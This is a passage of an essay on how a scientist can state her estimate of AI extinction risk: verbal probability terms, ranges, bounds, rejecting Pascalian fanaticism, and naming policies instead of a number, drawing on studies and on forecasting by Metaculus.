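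Saying "very unlikely" could backfire if the scientist means one in a million. With 8 billion lives at stake, she expects 8,000 deaths, but a listener who takes the phrase to mean 33 percent will think she expects 2.6 billion. "Rare" might not help much, since *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of studies on medical risk, found that people took it to mean 10 percent on average. Dhami and Mandel report that people multiply probabilities less accurately when the probabilities are in words, but the interviewer only needs a rough answer.

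We should be cautious about applying these results to extinction. Budescu and his colleagues didn't test any term meant for probabilities below 1 percent. The panel's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers that whole range, so it applies equally to one in a million and to the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent, which is 3,800 times higher. The climate panel also had definite ranges in mind, so readers could be right or wrong about them. Dhami and Mandel likewise limit their review to probabilities that someone could translate into numbers. The research therefore covers how listeners interpret speakers who have a probability and put it into words, but not speakers who have none or say nothing.

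Preferring words to numbers is common and needn't be a sign of evasion. *Verbal versus numerical probabilities* (Erev and Cohen, 1990) described a "preference paradox": people would rather give words but receive numbers. In the study, four basketball experts predicted events such as which team would win. According to *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* (Juanchich and Sirota), three of the experts used words for 25 of 26 predictions, while the fourth used numbers just as consistently. Another 21 people without special expertise used words about two-thirds of the time. The experts didn't use words more often when their listeners had money at stake, which is some evidence that they weren't choosing words to avoid blame for wrong predictions.

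That study was small, and later evidence is mixed. In one survey that Juanchich and Sirota cite, 45 percent of people usually preferred to give probabilities in words, and 70 percent preferred to receive them as numbers. In another, patients were almost evenly split over whether they wanted words or numbers from their doctors.

Juanchich and Sirota think that whether people express uncertainty in words or numbers depends on why they are uncertain. They interviewed 55 people and put the same questions to about 200 others online. When people lacked knowledge, for instance about whether Reynes is a village in France, they used words in 83 percent of the interview answers and 70 percent of the online ones. For questions about dice and cards, the figures were 36 and 30 percent. The difference almost disappeared in a third experiment, in which a pie chart gave people a precise probability for every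 question.

Uncertainty about AI extinction is much more like uncertainty about the village than about the dice, so we should expect many people to avoid giving a probability for it even if they have never heard of Pascal's mugging.

### Lina Khan's 15 percent

People also misread numbers. Lina Khan offered her 15 percent estimate as a sign of optimism, but it is only slightly below the one-in-six risk of death in Russian roulette, and with 8 billion lives at stake it means 1.2 billion expected deaths. She may have meant only that she was more optimistic than people who say 50 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most people lack the training to reason with very small or very large numbers, and instead sort them into categories such as "insignificantly small".

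Whatever she meant, the experts were bewildered because she gave the number. If she had only called herself a techno-optimist, many would have assumed she thought the risk was negligible, and nobody would have noticed the misunderstanding.

Listeners can also misunderstand what a stated probability means. The Cosmos Institute cites an investment strategist who told CNBC that there was a 50/50 chance of AI destroying humanity by mid-century. The average viewer would take this as an estimate of how likely the event is, but it only expressed how confident the strategist felt.

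Narayanan and Kapoor would rather "cut the charade of quantification". They strongly disagree with the statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, but praise the group for its bluntness. The statement gives no probability. Omitting one would avoid false precision, but readers could still imagine any probability they liked and think that everyone who signed the statement agreed with them.

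### What she could say instead

The scientist could give a range, such as "between one in a million and 10 percent". The post that opens the online discussion recommends this for most people. Listeners learn how unsure she is, but the Pascalian argument still works with a range like this if the stakes are large enough.

Listeners may also misunderstand the range. Dhami and Mandel report that some people take the upper or lower end as the most likely value. An interviewer who wants a single number could take an average, but the result depends on how likely she thinks each part of the range is, which she hasn't told him. If every probability in the range is equally likely to be right, the average is 5 percent. If each tenfold step is equally likely, so that the true figure is as likely to be between 1 and 10 percent as between one in a million and one in 100,000, the average is about 0.9 percent.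 In both cases, most of the average comes from the top of the range.

She could instead give a bound, such as "below 1 in 1,000". If only people now alive count, this justifies refusing the example precaution, and she doesn't have to choose between 1 in 10,000 and one in a billion. Bounds are most useful when they match the break-even probability for an actual decision. But this bound doesn't block the Pascalian argument, because the interviewer can accept it and add 10^16 future lives to the stakes. A lower bound such as "above 1 percent" helps him, since it justifies the precaution without counting future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor would want evidence for a bound, just as they do for a number.

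She could state a number and also reject fanaticism: "I'd guess about 2 percent by 2100. But I don't think a one-in-a-trillion chance should decide everything just because someone can imagine enough future people." This blocks the Pascalian argument by rejecting its decision rule, and listeners learn both her credence and her principle, so they can challenge either. She still has to answer the ordinary expected-value argument, as she should, because a 2 percent chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, twenty times as many as the precaution would cause.

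One drawback is that a journalist may quote her 2 percent and leave out the rest. She can reduce the risk of misunderstanding by saying what event she means and how she arrived at her guess, as Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to do. She could also follow the post's advice to distinguish the overall risk from the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques. If she has a credence and is willing to share it, this is her best option, because it answers the argument she is worried about and doesn't hide anything relevant to the other one.

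### Naming policies without a number

Someone who doesn't want to share a number could name policies that are worth having across the whole range of estimates. This states her advice openly, whereas vague words may imply advice she didn't intend. Collins and Mandel (2019) found in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* that verbal probabilities convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers do the opposite. Someone who says "unlikely" may therefore seem to be advising against precautions when she only meant to avoid a number.

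Narayanan and Kapoor say that suitable policies exist, but they leave the details for later essays. They also want governments to respond more readily to new evidence. The Cosmos Institute lists what institutions already do when they can't calculate the odds:

- They fund several approaches at once.
- They set thresholds for observable harms.
- They look for the cheapest reversible measures.
- They require visible milestones before they commit more money.
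- They stay able to change course.

The interviewer then has no probability to multiply and has to discuss what the measures would do. Discussing measures can also reveal agreement. One contributor to the online discussion recalls a fruitless argument about free speech that ended quickly once he described the rules he wanted for social media. Similarly, people with P(doom)s of 1 percent and 50 percent can both support the example precaution if they expect it to remove the whole risk.

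It is hard to discuss policies for preventing extinction for long without using probabilities. Yudkowsky asks what minimum policy would prevent extinction. One contributor objects that every policy leaves some chance of it, and asks whether he means 50 percent, 10 percent, 1 percent or zero. Another suggests reducing the risk from AI to about the background risk of nuclear war, but checking whether a policy does that requires comparing two probabilities.

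The Cosmos Institute's list has similar limits. Thresholds for observable harm help only if smaller disasters come before the fatal one. Funding several approaches doesn't settle how to divide money between AI and pandemics, and the Institute admits that research findings about deceptive AI don't either. The Institute points out that governments prepare for pandemics without a headline probability, but governments know that several pandemics have happened in the past century or so. The list works well for cheap measures that governments can undo. The scientist can't use it to decide whether to accept a precaution that would lose 8 million lives, because that depends on how likely extinction is.

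An employee of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, raised a similar objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. The employee asked what range of estimates their policies should suit and, if restrictions would increase the risk, by how much. The employee argues that probabilities help policymakers even with unprecedented events, because people can compare them and see how they change with new evidence. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of Russia invading Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34 percent. They raised it to 45 percent by late January and 70 percent by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Meanwhile, news readers had to interpret phrases like "probably won't" and "distinct possibility".

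This is a striking success, but only one case, and wars have far more precedents than AI extinction does. The two sides' views also overlap, since the employee says that the exact spread of P(doom) estimates matters less to policymakers than identifying what would come before a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor welcome forecasts of AI milestones.

The employee also imagines two people, one who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10 percent. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1 percent chance, raises her estimate of extinction to 1 in 1,000. The second, who had given it an 80 percent chance, moves only to 10.2 percent.

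The first person's numbers are inconsistent. If she gives the attack a 1 percent chance and would put extinction at 1 in 1,000 after it, then her probability of extinction before the attack should be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the one in a million she started with. The mistake helps the employee's case, because nobody could have found it if she had only said that the risk was negligible.
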